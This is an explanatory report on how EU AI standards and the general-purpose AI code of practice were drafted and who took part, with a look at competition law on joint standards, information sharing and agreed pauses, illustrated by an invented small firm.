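Not every rich company is active in these committees. Roberts and Ziosi heard that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent. These developers have no tradition of standards work, and their products, unlike internet equipment, can function without common standards. Many prefer faster bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike OpenAI, companies such as IBM and Microsoft have decades of experience with standards, so experience seems to matter as well as money.

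According to the same interviews, the time and money required keep out small and medium-sized enterprises, civil society, and countries in the Global South. Roberts and Ziosi focused on standards for fairness in language models and chose their interviewees for variety, so their results may not hold for every AI standard. They also report insiders' observations rather than a count of participants.

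They recommend that standards bodies focus on well-established problems and leave the newest testing methods to industry consortia and government institutes. This makes sense, because an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months and a model may be out of date by then. But a body such as the Forum, which Tarn can't join, would then develop a test before it reached a committee where Tarn's country has a vote.

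### Two counts of who takes part

There are two counts of JTC 21's members, and they seem to contradict each other. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who were involved in the committee, mostly by searching LinkedIn for its name:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
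| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies make up 55% of the committee's members in one count. But the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half, based on a questionnaire the committee sent to members in March 2025. The two counts were only a few months apart, so a change in membership is unlikely to explain the difference.

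The categories alone could explain how both statements are true of the same committee. Many consultants work alone or in tiny firms and might well tick "independent" on a form. If all 24 consultants did so, and the 29 others were mostly civil servants and similar people, companies would account for 38% of the 143 people and everyone else for 62%.

The choice matters because consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, so a consultant's employer reveals little about the client. An independent consultant might be working for Microsoft, for Tarn, or for nobody.

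How each side gathered its data could also have affected the results. Consultants, unlike civil servants, have an obvious reason to advertise their membership online, since it helps them find clients. The LinkedIn search may therefore have overstated the share of consultants, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some people were more likely than others to mention their membership.

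The questionnaire could have the opposite fault if people from industry were less likely to answer. Suppose JTC 21 has 200 experts and 110 of them, or 55%, come from companies and consultancies. If 40% of those experts and 60% of the others reply, 44 replies will come from industry and 54 from everyone else. People from outside industry would then make up 55% of the replies but only 45% of the members.

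It is hard to say which of these explanations is right, because the full results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform closed to the public. The Commission has told the public only "more than half", without the number of replies. In January 2025, before the questionnaire, it acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

Neither count shows how many small firms take part. Corporate Europe Observatory separated multinationals from other companies in places but did not sort all 54 company representatives by size. Most of the European firms it found had only one representative, and some of those firms may be small. The 24 consultants include people from Deloitte and Ernst & Young, but others may run businesses smaller than Tarn. The published list of questionnaire subjects includes country, gender, experience, interests represented and time given, but not company size.

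Counting committee members would only partly measure whether small firms are included. If only five members of a national committee write standards, it matters more whether one of them comes from a small firm than whether small firms make up 5% or 15% of the membership.

### What Europe has done to include small firms

The main remedy is Small Business Standards, which represents SMEs. It is one of four organisations that EU law recognises as representing weaker groups in standards work. The others represent consumers, workers and the environment. The Commission pays Small Business Standards about €1.65 million a year on average, the most of the four. If an experienced expert costs €200,000 a year including travel, that would pay for about eight people to cover all its standards work, including AI.

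The organisation has no vote in JTC 21, but it convenes the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment (the checks that show whether a system meets the rules). A convenor runs the meetings and can judge when the group has reached consensus. A convenor who openly favoured one side would soon lose the group's trust, but even a neutral one can make sure someone asks how a company with thirty employees would meet a requirement.

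This working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 in October 2025 and was the first to get a requested standard to public enquiry. Evidently, a group led by a small-business body can finish its work. It is harder to tell whether that leadership made the text easier for small firms to follow. The best test would be to measure what a few of them spend on following EN 18286, now that they can try.

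Small Business Standards and the trade union confederation also proposed the inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. The group meets monthly, ran the questionnaire and helps produce the newsletter, which is free and had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. The newsletter gives the dates of enquiries, which helps firms that have nobody to follow the committee. The group has proposed measures to widen participation, but these are on the closed platform with the questionnaire's results.

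The EU also subsidizes individual experts. It funds StandICT.eu, which supports experts who need money to take part, and has offered grants to recruit outside experts from SMEs, universities and civil society. With EU support, AFNOR, the French standards body, has been developing training for new members of JTC 21, which could shorten the 18 months that a newcomer may need.

In its replies to Corporate Europe Observatory and the Ombudsman, the Commission gave no figures on whether these subsidies have brought in more small firms. Its 2025 evaluation of EU standards law found that EU money covers most of the costs of the four recognised organisations, but that they still struggled with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calls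 for more funding and simpler access for SMEs.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

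In its February 2026 reply, the Commission defended industry's role. It argued that writing these standards takes detailed technical knowledge and that companies are their main users. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must have no conflict of interest. Under such a rule, any company that provides AI systems would have to leave JTC 21. This would also hurt small developers such as Tarn, which provides an AI system.

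The Commission's case against publishing affiliations is weaker. It argued that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. This is a reasonable argument for keeping drafts private, but not for withholding affiliations, because people don't buy standards to learn where the authors work. The Commission also cited personal data protection in its earlier reply. JTC 21 could protect personal data by publishing totals for each type and size of employer, without naming anyone.

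At present, even the Commission can't easily tell how many experts share an employer. The list its officials can access shows which national body appointed each expert, but no other affiliation. An expert appointed by DIN could work for a German start-up or for Amazon.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusion, but that important questions about transparency remained. EU judges had ruled that the public should have access to finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether this also applied to minutes and lists of participants.

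Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation.

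She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so. The finding clears the Commission of failing in its duties, but it doesn't settle which of the two counts is more accurate or how many people from firms like Tarn take part.

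## Drafting by independent experts: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI was written by people outside the companies that would have to follow it. Thirteen independent experts served as chairs and vice-chairs and began work in September 2024. About 1,000 participants commented on successive drafts. Unlike the national bodies in JTC 21, they had no vote, and the chairs decided what to change. The finished code came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was adequate.

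The Commission needed a text quickly because the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and technical standards can take years (Soder and Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025). The code took eleven months. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source models. A third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the most advanced models.

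### One round of drafting

The Commission's AI Office opened applications on 30 July 2024 and, according to the European Commission, closed them on 25 August. A small firm whose staff were on holiday that month could easily have missed the deadline. Tarn, the invented thirty-person company, could have applied as a downstream provider, although its speech model is not general-purpose.

The participants formed four working groups, each with its own chairs. In each round, the chairs published a draft, discussed it with the groups, collected written comments and revised it. The timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows how this worked for the second draft:

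| Date | Step | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft published, with an online survey for comments | All participants |
| Week of 13 January 2025 | Working group meetings | All participants |
| Week of 20 January | Workshops with the chairs | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Week of 20 January | Meeting with the chairs | Member states' representatives |
| 27 January | Plenary to sum up the round | All participants |
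| 11 March | Third draft published | All participants |

Commenting was fairly cheap. If Tarn's engineer had spent two weeks on each of the three drafts, it would have cost Tarn $28,800, or 0.7% of its revenue. A half-time seat in a JTC 21 working group costs more than four times that amount each year.

Small participants had much less opportunity to contribute in the meetings. Participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They could apply to speak about a document, but the deadline sometimes passed before they received it. These details come from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

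A voting system like this favours concerns that many participants share. A question about what a measure would cost a thirty-person company would probably have needed support from other small companies, which would have had trouble finding one another. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards.

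The timetable was also hard on anyone without policy staff. The third draft arrived almost a month late and without warning, and the working groups met the following week. Civil society groups often had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Many small firms would have had nobody who could drop other work at such short notice.

### The workshops for model providers

The main complaint about the process concerns the providers' workshops. Providers could attend the working groups like everyone else, but they also had separate workshops where they could talk to the chairs directly. In the second round, these workshops took place a week after the working groups, so providers could respond to what others had said without the others hearing their replies.

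Drawing on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in the drafting. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of a reported list of workshop invitees, so the AI Office seems to have invited just over thirty. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to the workshops.

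If speaking time in a two-hour meeting were divided equally, thirty-two companies would each have almost four minutes, while 350 organisations would each have about twenty seconds.

Before the first workshop, the European Commission gave its reasons in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), describing the providers as the code's main addressees and the workshops as a way for them to discuss each draft with the chairs. This is the usual practical argument for consulting the firms that a rule will bind, and it applies to small providers as much as to large ones. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

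The workshops took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Because the workshops were closed, the AI Office promised all participants high-level minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them. The Commission and the AI Office had not replied to the two groups' questions when the report was published. If the sources are right, the AI Office failed to provide the only safeguard that would have let outsiders answer the providers' arguments.

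Google also objected, in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, as the companies invited to the workshops made up only about 8% of the participating organisations. But the other 92% could not meet the chairs in a small group, although civil society did get one workshop after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human-rights organisation, said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

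Whether a small firm was invited depended mainly on whether it made general-purpose models. The list included Google and two smaller developers, France's Mistral AI and Finland's Silo AI. Organisations that represent small and medium-sized enterprises were left out, as were small firms that only build on other companies' models. Tarn would have been in the large group, where it would have had about twenty seconds.

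There is little evidence about small developers' own experience. Nobody quoted in the two groups' report works for a small developer, and most represent civil society groups, writers or think tanks. Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in early 2025 that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. This suggests that at least one smaller developer was less worried about rules than some larger ones, but Mensch was not talking about access to the chairs.

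### Who summarised the comments

Comments from hundreds of organisations had to be read within a few weeks, and the AI Office had help from three outside contractors: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting.

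Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to large model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, which charges members €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the two groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but he thought they could still be a problem from a democratic point of view. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

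A short comment from an unknown firm depends heavily on whoever summarises it. If a contractor had reduced Tarn's three pages to "an SME finds the testing schedule burdensome", the chairs would have missed the firm's explanation of why the schedule fails. Google depended less on the summaries because it could repeat its point in a workshop. Nobody has shown that the contractors slanted a summary.

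### Following two provisions through the drafts

The clearest evidence of influence concerns discrimination. The second draft required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, but only to consider a list of additional risks. In papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording for moving discrimination to the list of additional risks, and the third draft moved it there.

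Under the third draft, a developer had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that assessing various systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Reporters Without Borders left the process over what it called the exorbitant weight of industry.

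The two companies got what they asked for, but their request may not be why the chairs moved the risk. The chairs may have had a legal reason, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. Small developers had little at stake, because the change affected only the most advanced models.

Copyright mattered to many more developers. The second draft called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers get from others. Google and Microsoft argued that the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof. Under the third draft, developers only had to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information about such datasets. The third draft also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

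Small developers probably gained from these changes too. If a lawyer needs two days to check each dataset, a developer that buys ten needs twenty days of legal work, which is a much greater burden for a start-up than for Google. Small developers might therefore have asked for the same changes, so the resulting text doesn't reveal who persuaded the chairs. The main losers were writers and other rights-holders, many of whom also work alone or in very small firms.

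It is hard to say who influenced other changes. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts included provisions on whistleblowers, while the final code only refers to the existing EU directive. That directive probably would not protect an employee in the United States. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempts providers from reporting some energy use that the AI Act requires them to record. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

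These examples provide more evidence about Google and Microsoft than about small firms, partly because the two companies' papers leaked. If the AI Office had published a table with each draft listing the main comments and the chairs' reasons for accepting or rejecting them, it would be easier to judge whose comments made a difference. Tarn could also have used the table to find out whether anyone had considered its three pages.

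### Refusal as a bargaining tool

Even with independent experts drafting the code, large companies still had influence because they could refuse to sign it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the big providers' signatures. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation.

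If the Commission judged the code by its signatories' share of Europe's AI use, a developer with 20% of the market could remove much of the code's value by refusing to sign. It would take refusals from 200 developers with 0.1% each to have the same effect. One small developer's refusal would hardly affect this code, whereas in 2022 Cohere could threaten to leave a statement that had only three authors.

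*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argues that some people in the EU treated the signatures of the largest companies as the measure of the code's success, which let those companies use a refusal to sign as leverage to weaken the text. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a principal adviser at the Commission. He and Oueslati also wrote that, near the end, the Commission held one-to-one meetings with a few leading US companies and showed them the latest version when others could not see it. They gave no source for this. If true, it gave those companies a bigger advantage than the workshops did, because the workshops included some smaller developers.

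As a remedy, they proposed that the Commission adopt the code whether or not these companies signed. If the Commission also gave the code general validity, a company would gain much less by refusing to sign. But small developers that disliked the text would also lose the option to refuse.

The code also came under political pressure. After criticism from Meta and Google, the Commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, promised in February 2025 that it would not create "any extra burden". That spring, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code, according to Euronews (2025). The chairs were independent of the companies, but the Commission they were writing for wanted the companies to accept the code.

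### Who signed

When the code came out, Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and invited all providers to join, as AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, about three weeks after the code's release. Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

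The latest list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list gives no sizes, so this grouping is approximate:

| Group | Full signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, ServiceNow | 5 |
| Leading AI laboratories | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
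| Members of larger corporate groups | Almawave, Fastweb | 2 |
| Better-funded smaller developers | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral AI, WRITER | 6 |
| Other, mostly small companies | AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Dweve, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias | 6 |

More than half of the signatories are in the last two groups. This is a much wider mix than in the Frontier Model Forum. Five of the Forum's six members also signed the code.

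Meta is the exception. It had a place in the workshops, and the third draft went some way towards the industry's demands, but Meta still refused to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati date its refusal to February 2025, five months before the final text. However, De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that by August 2026 Meta had accepted a separate EU code on labelling content made with AI.

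Apple and Hugging Face were also on the reported list of workshop invitees but are not listed as signatories. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules, noted in February that Chinese developers are also missing. The list may be incomplete, because the Commission names only signatories that agree to be named.

The number of small signatories has fallen. An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. Eight of those are no longer on it, and all eight appear to be small: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, has been added. If the eight are small, the last group's share of signatories fell from 13 of 28 (46%) to 6 of 21 (29%).

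The Commission's list doesn't explain why the eight companies are missing. Companies may withdraw at any time, so the eight may have decided that the code wasn't worth the trouble, which would be a bad sign for small firms. Or some of them may not have made general-purpose models and had no need to sign, in which case the earlier list overstated how many small developers had joined.

A signature is also weak evidence that a small developer liked the text. According to the European Commission, a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance with the AI Act in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. If the comparison takes an expert one month, it costs about $20,000. Meta can afford that, but for a developer with Tarn's revenue it would be 0.5% of a year's sales, not counting the cost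 of answering further questions from the AI Office.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A small developer could therefore sign a code it thinks is badly written because it can't afford to comply in another way.

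As with the Seoul commitments, the signatures don't show who helped draft the code. Any provider may sign, including one that only plans to build a general-purpose model.

### Interpreting and updating the code

Phrases such as "reasonable efforts" leave much to interpretation, so companies can still influence what the code means after signing it. In February 2026, the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce where they can do this. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) explains that the AI Office chairs the taskforce and that joining is voluntary. Most signatories have joined. Members discuss how to apply the code and may comment on draft guidance, although the AI Office still holds its usual public consultations.

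A small signatory formally has the same standing as Google. Membership depends on signing the code, and Werner's account of the rules includes no extra rights for larger companies. Any developer that signs can therefore talk to the regulator in a group of about twenty, which is better access than most small firms had during the drafting.

Taking part in the Taskforce takes time. The rules require only one meeting a year, but the Taskforce held its fourth on 17 July 2026, less than six months after it began. If each meeting takes one day of an expert's time, four cost about $4,000. Following the guidance between meetings costs more.

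The July meeting covered copyright, and safety and security, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The code's drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to between five and fifteen providers at any time, so most small signatories had no duties under it. These signatories had good reason to leave the safety discussion to larger companies, but any that later builds a more advanced model will be subject to the outcome.

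The Taskforce is also much narrower than the drafting process. Tarn could comment on the drafts as a downstream provider, but it has no general-purpose model, so it can't sign the code or join the Taskforce, which is for signatories. The Taskforce may consult outsiders, and the AI Office publishes summaries of the Taskforce's meetings, leaving out commercially confidential details. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, so Tarn could at least complain if a supplier did not give it the information it needs.

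The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of one commitment in the code's safety chapter, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that the whole arrangement works. The analysis takes account of the EU principle of proportionality and ends with practical priorities and a checklist. A young company could use the checklist without attending any meetings, and the checklist may help it more than a seat on the Taskforce would.

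The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It may propose a streamlined procedure for updates, and it has not committed to using independent chairs and open working groups again. It has promised to share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign. Unless it also asks for comments before the text is final, small signatories will have to either accept the new version or do without the code's benefits.

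## What competition law allows and requires when companies agree on rules

The companies that write shared norms are usually competitors, and competition law (antitrust law, in the United States) limits what competitors may agree on. It can forbid a safety agreement even if every company means well. It also gives small firms some protection. For example, Tarn, the invented thirty-person company, can sue larger rivals if they rig a standard to keep it out of the market.

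### Why the law is kinder to standards

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two main ways, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

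Suppose four companies sell speech models to hospitals and agree to release nothing new before 2028. Hospitals lose the better products that competition would have brought. If the four instead agree on one way to measure errors, hospitals can compare their products more easily, and the companies have to compete harder. But a standard can also do harm, for example if the four choose a test that a fifth company's good product can't pass.

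EU law has a similar ban, in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors), an agreement on a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- participation is unrestricted;
- the procedure for adopting the standard is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with the standard;
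- anyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An agreement that fails one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the companies lose the presumption in their favour. Under the guidelines, a closed group can also reduce the harm by keeping outsiders informed and consulting them as the work goes on. Tarn therefore has no absolute right to take part, but its larger rivals have a legal reason to let it. It is enough for them to leave participation open, even if Tarn can't afford the $120,000 a year for half an expert's time.

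The United States protects standards bodies through a 2004 statute, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. Courts must judge such a body's standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the authorities in advance is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. To qualify, it needs procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Frontier Model Forum, with six members, would struggle to show openness or balance, as would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran it alone.

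The statute protects the body but not the participating companies, so a company that rigs a vote can still face triple damages.

Small firms have more freedom when they cooperate with one another. Under another Commission notice, an agreement between competitors who together have at most 10% of the market normally falls outside the EU ban, unless its object is to restrict competition. Thirty companies like Tarn could probably draft their own test on that basis. US guidelines from 2000 had a similar safety zone for collaborations with up to 20% of the market, but the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew them in late 2024, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

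### Allied Tube v. Indian Head

The best-known US case on a rigged standard is about electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Most conduit was steel, but a company called Indian Head made it from plastic. A private body, the National Fire Protection Association, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Many insurers, inspectors and contractors also rejected products that the Code didn't approve.

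In 1980 Indian Head proposed adding plastic conduit to the next edition. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority of the members present at the association's annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, agreed with others in the steel business to pack the association's meeting. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, or about $435 per recruit.

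At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted no, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had got around the rules but hadn't broken them. Indian Head then sued. A jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples to $11.4 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict, an appeals court restored it, and in 1988 the Supreme Court sided with Indian Head by seven votes to two.

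Allied argued that US law lets competitors lobby the government together, even for selfish reasons, and that packing the meeting was lobbying because governments adopted the Code. The Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the outcome. Antitrust law lets such companies set standards only on the understanding that they will be nonpartisan. Allied could argue against plastic conduit with accurate scientific evidence, but it could not pack the meeting with people who shared its commercial interest.

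The damages covered only the sales Indian Head lost because the market itself followed the Code. The Court did not decide whether Allied would also have been liable for sales lost because governments made the Code law.

A large AI developer could therefore follow all of a committee's rules and still lose in court. But packing a vote with silent recruits is an extreme case, and it is much harder to accuse a multinational of the same thing when it sends experts who do real work on ten national committees. Tarn would also need patience, because eight years passed between Indian Head's proposal and the Supreme Court's decision.

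### Sharing information on dangerous capabilities

A developer that discovers its model can help someone attack a power grid probably takes little legal risk by warning its competitors. Felstead thinks courts would uphold most joint safety work of this kind if challenged. The danger comes from other information the companies disclose. For example, a warning about an unreleased model may reveal its release date, and competitors who know one another's release dates can more easily avoid competing.

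The companies' lawyers still seem cautious. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, the use of one model's output to train another. According to Just Security, he added that they had not discussed how to counter it.

Leaving small rivals out doesn't by itself make the exchange unlawful, but it adds a second risk if outsiders need the information to compete. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expelling a member from a buying group doesn't automatically break the law unless the group has market power or sole access to something competitors need. Under the EU guidelines, an exclusive exchange can shut out other companies only if the information is very important and the group covers a large part of the market.

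If hospitals began to demand proof that a model resists all known jailbreaks, and only the Forum's six members had the full collection of those jailbreaks, Tarn would have a reasonable complaint. The Forum could answer that it must stay small to keep the collection secret, but its answer would be stronger if it also offered to have someone test outsiders' models against the collection.

### Agreeing on common tests

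Small firms have the most legal protection when companies agree on a test. A voluntary test that anyone may help write and anyone may run would easily meet the EU conditions. If six large developers wrote the test in private, it would fail the first condition and probably the second. The legal risk would increase further if they persuaded hospitals to buy only models that pass.

In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas industry association had twice refused its seal of approval to a company's burner, and gas utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The company claimed that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a boycott that was illegal *per se*. An AI version might be a group of developers and cloud companies that agree not to host any model without the group's certificate.

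A hard test is lawful if there is a good reason for the difficulty. Tarn would have a weak case if its model failed because it misheard the names of drugs. It would have a stronger case if the test took twenty people to run and the large developers had refused to consider a cheaper one that would catch the same errors.

### Agreeing to delay or limit a model

An agreement to hold back a product is the riskiest of the three. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for agreed limits on capability belongs in this group. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have described a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead compares the legal risk of four versions:

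| Version | What makes a developer pause | Risk under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | A promise to the other developers | High; a court could find it illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | Lower, but one firm's failure still holds back the others |
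| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None |

An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if it is meant to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

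Political backing isn't a safe defence either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' approval did not protect oil companies that had fixed prices without authority from Congress. So President Trump's support for the September accord would probably not protect its six signatories if they began discussing release dates instead of safety standards at their regular meetings.

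Including small rivals in a pause can increase the legal risk. If developers with 80% of sales agree to wait, customers can still buy from the developers with the other 20%. If small developers with another 15% join, only 5% is left, and customers have more reason to sue. Small firms left out of a pause might benefit, because they get time to catch up. But it would look like a boycott if the large developers tried to make outsiders wait too, for instance by asking cloud companies to refuse them computing power.

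In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Within a week, customers sued those three companies and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. They say this could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The lawsuit does not prove that such an agreement exists, but it shows why the companies' lawyers worry.

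### Proposals for clearer rules

*AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, 2021) examines several proposed forms of cooperation, mainly under EU law. One is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI and to help it instead. The paper argues that competition law could hinder useful cooperation, but that companies could reduce the conflict by designing their agreements carefully.

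Under EU law, an agreement between companies that restricts competition can still be lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. Companies that shut out their small rivals would find the last two conditions harder to meet.

In a 2025 paper, Felstead suggests amending the US statute that protects joint research to also cover narrow, time-limited pauses for safety. Companies can already ask the Department of Justice or the FTC for an opinion on a planned agreement, but the answer often takes months. According to Just Security, legal uncertainty may be an even greater barrier for start-ups. If Tarn needed 40 hours of advice at $900 an hour before joining one exchange, it would pay $36,000, or 0.9% of its revenue.

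The most detailed proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or assistance, or agree to delay or limit AI, but only if their sole purpose was to reduce listed risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. The companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith. Before any agreed delay, they would have to notify the Department of Justice, which could still ask a court to stop them in some cases.

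The exemption is open to companies of every size. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the president of ACT, a technology trade association, expects it to help "frontier labs and other AI developers". Google also supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Just Security's article makes a strong case for the bill but isn't neutral, because its writers had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors.

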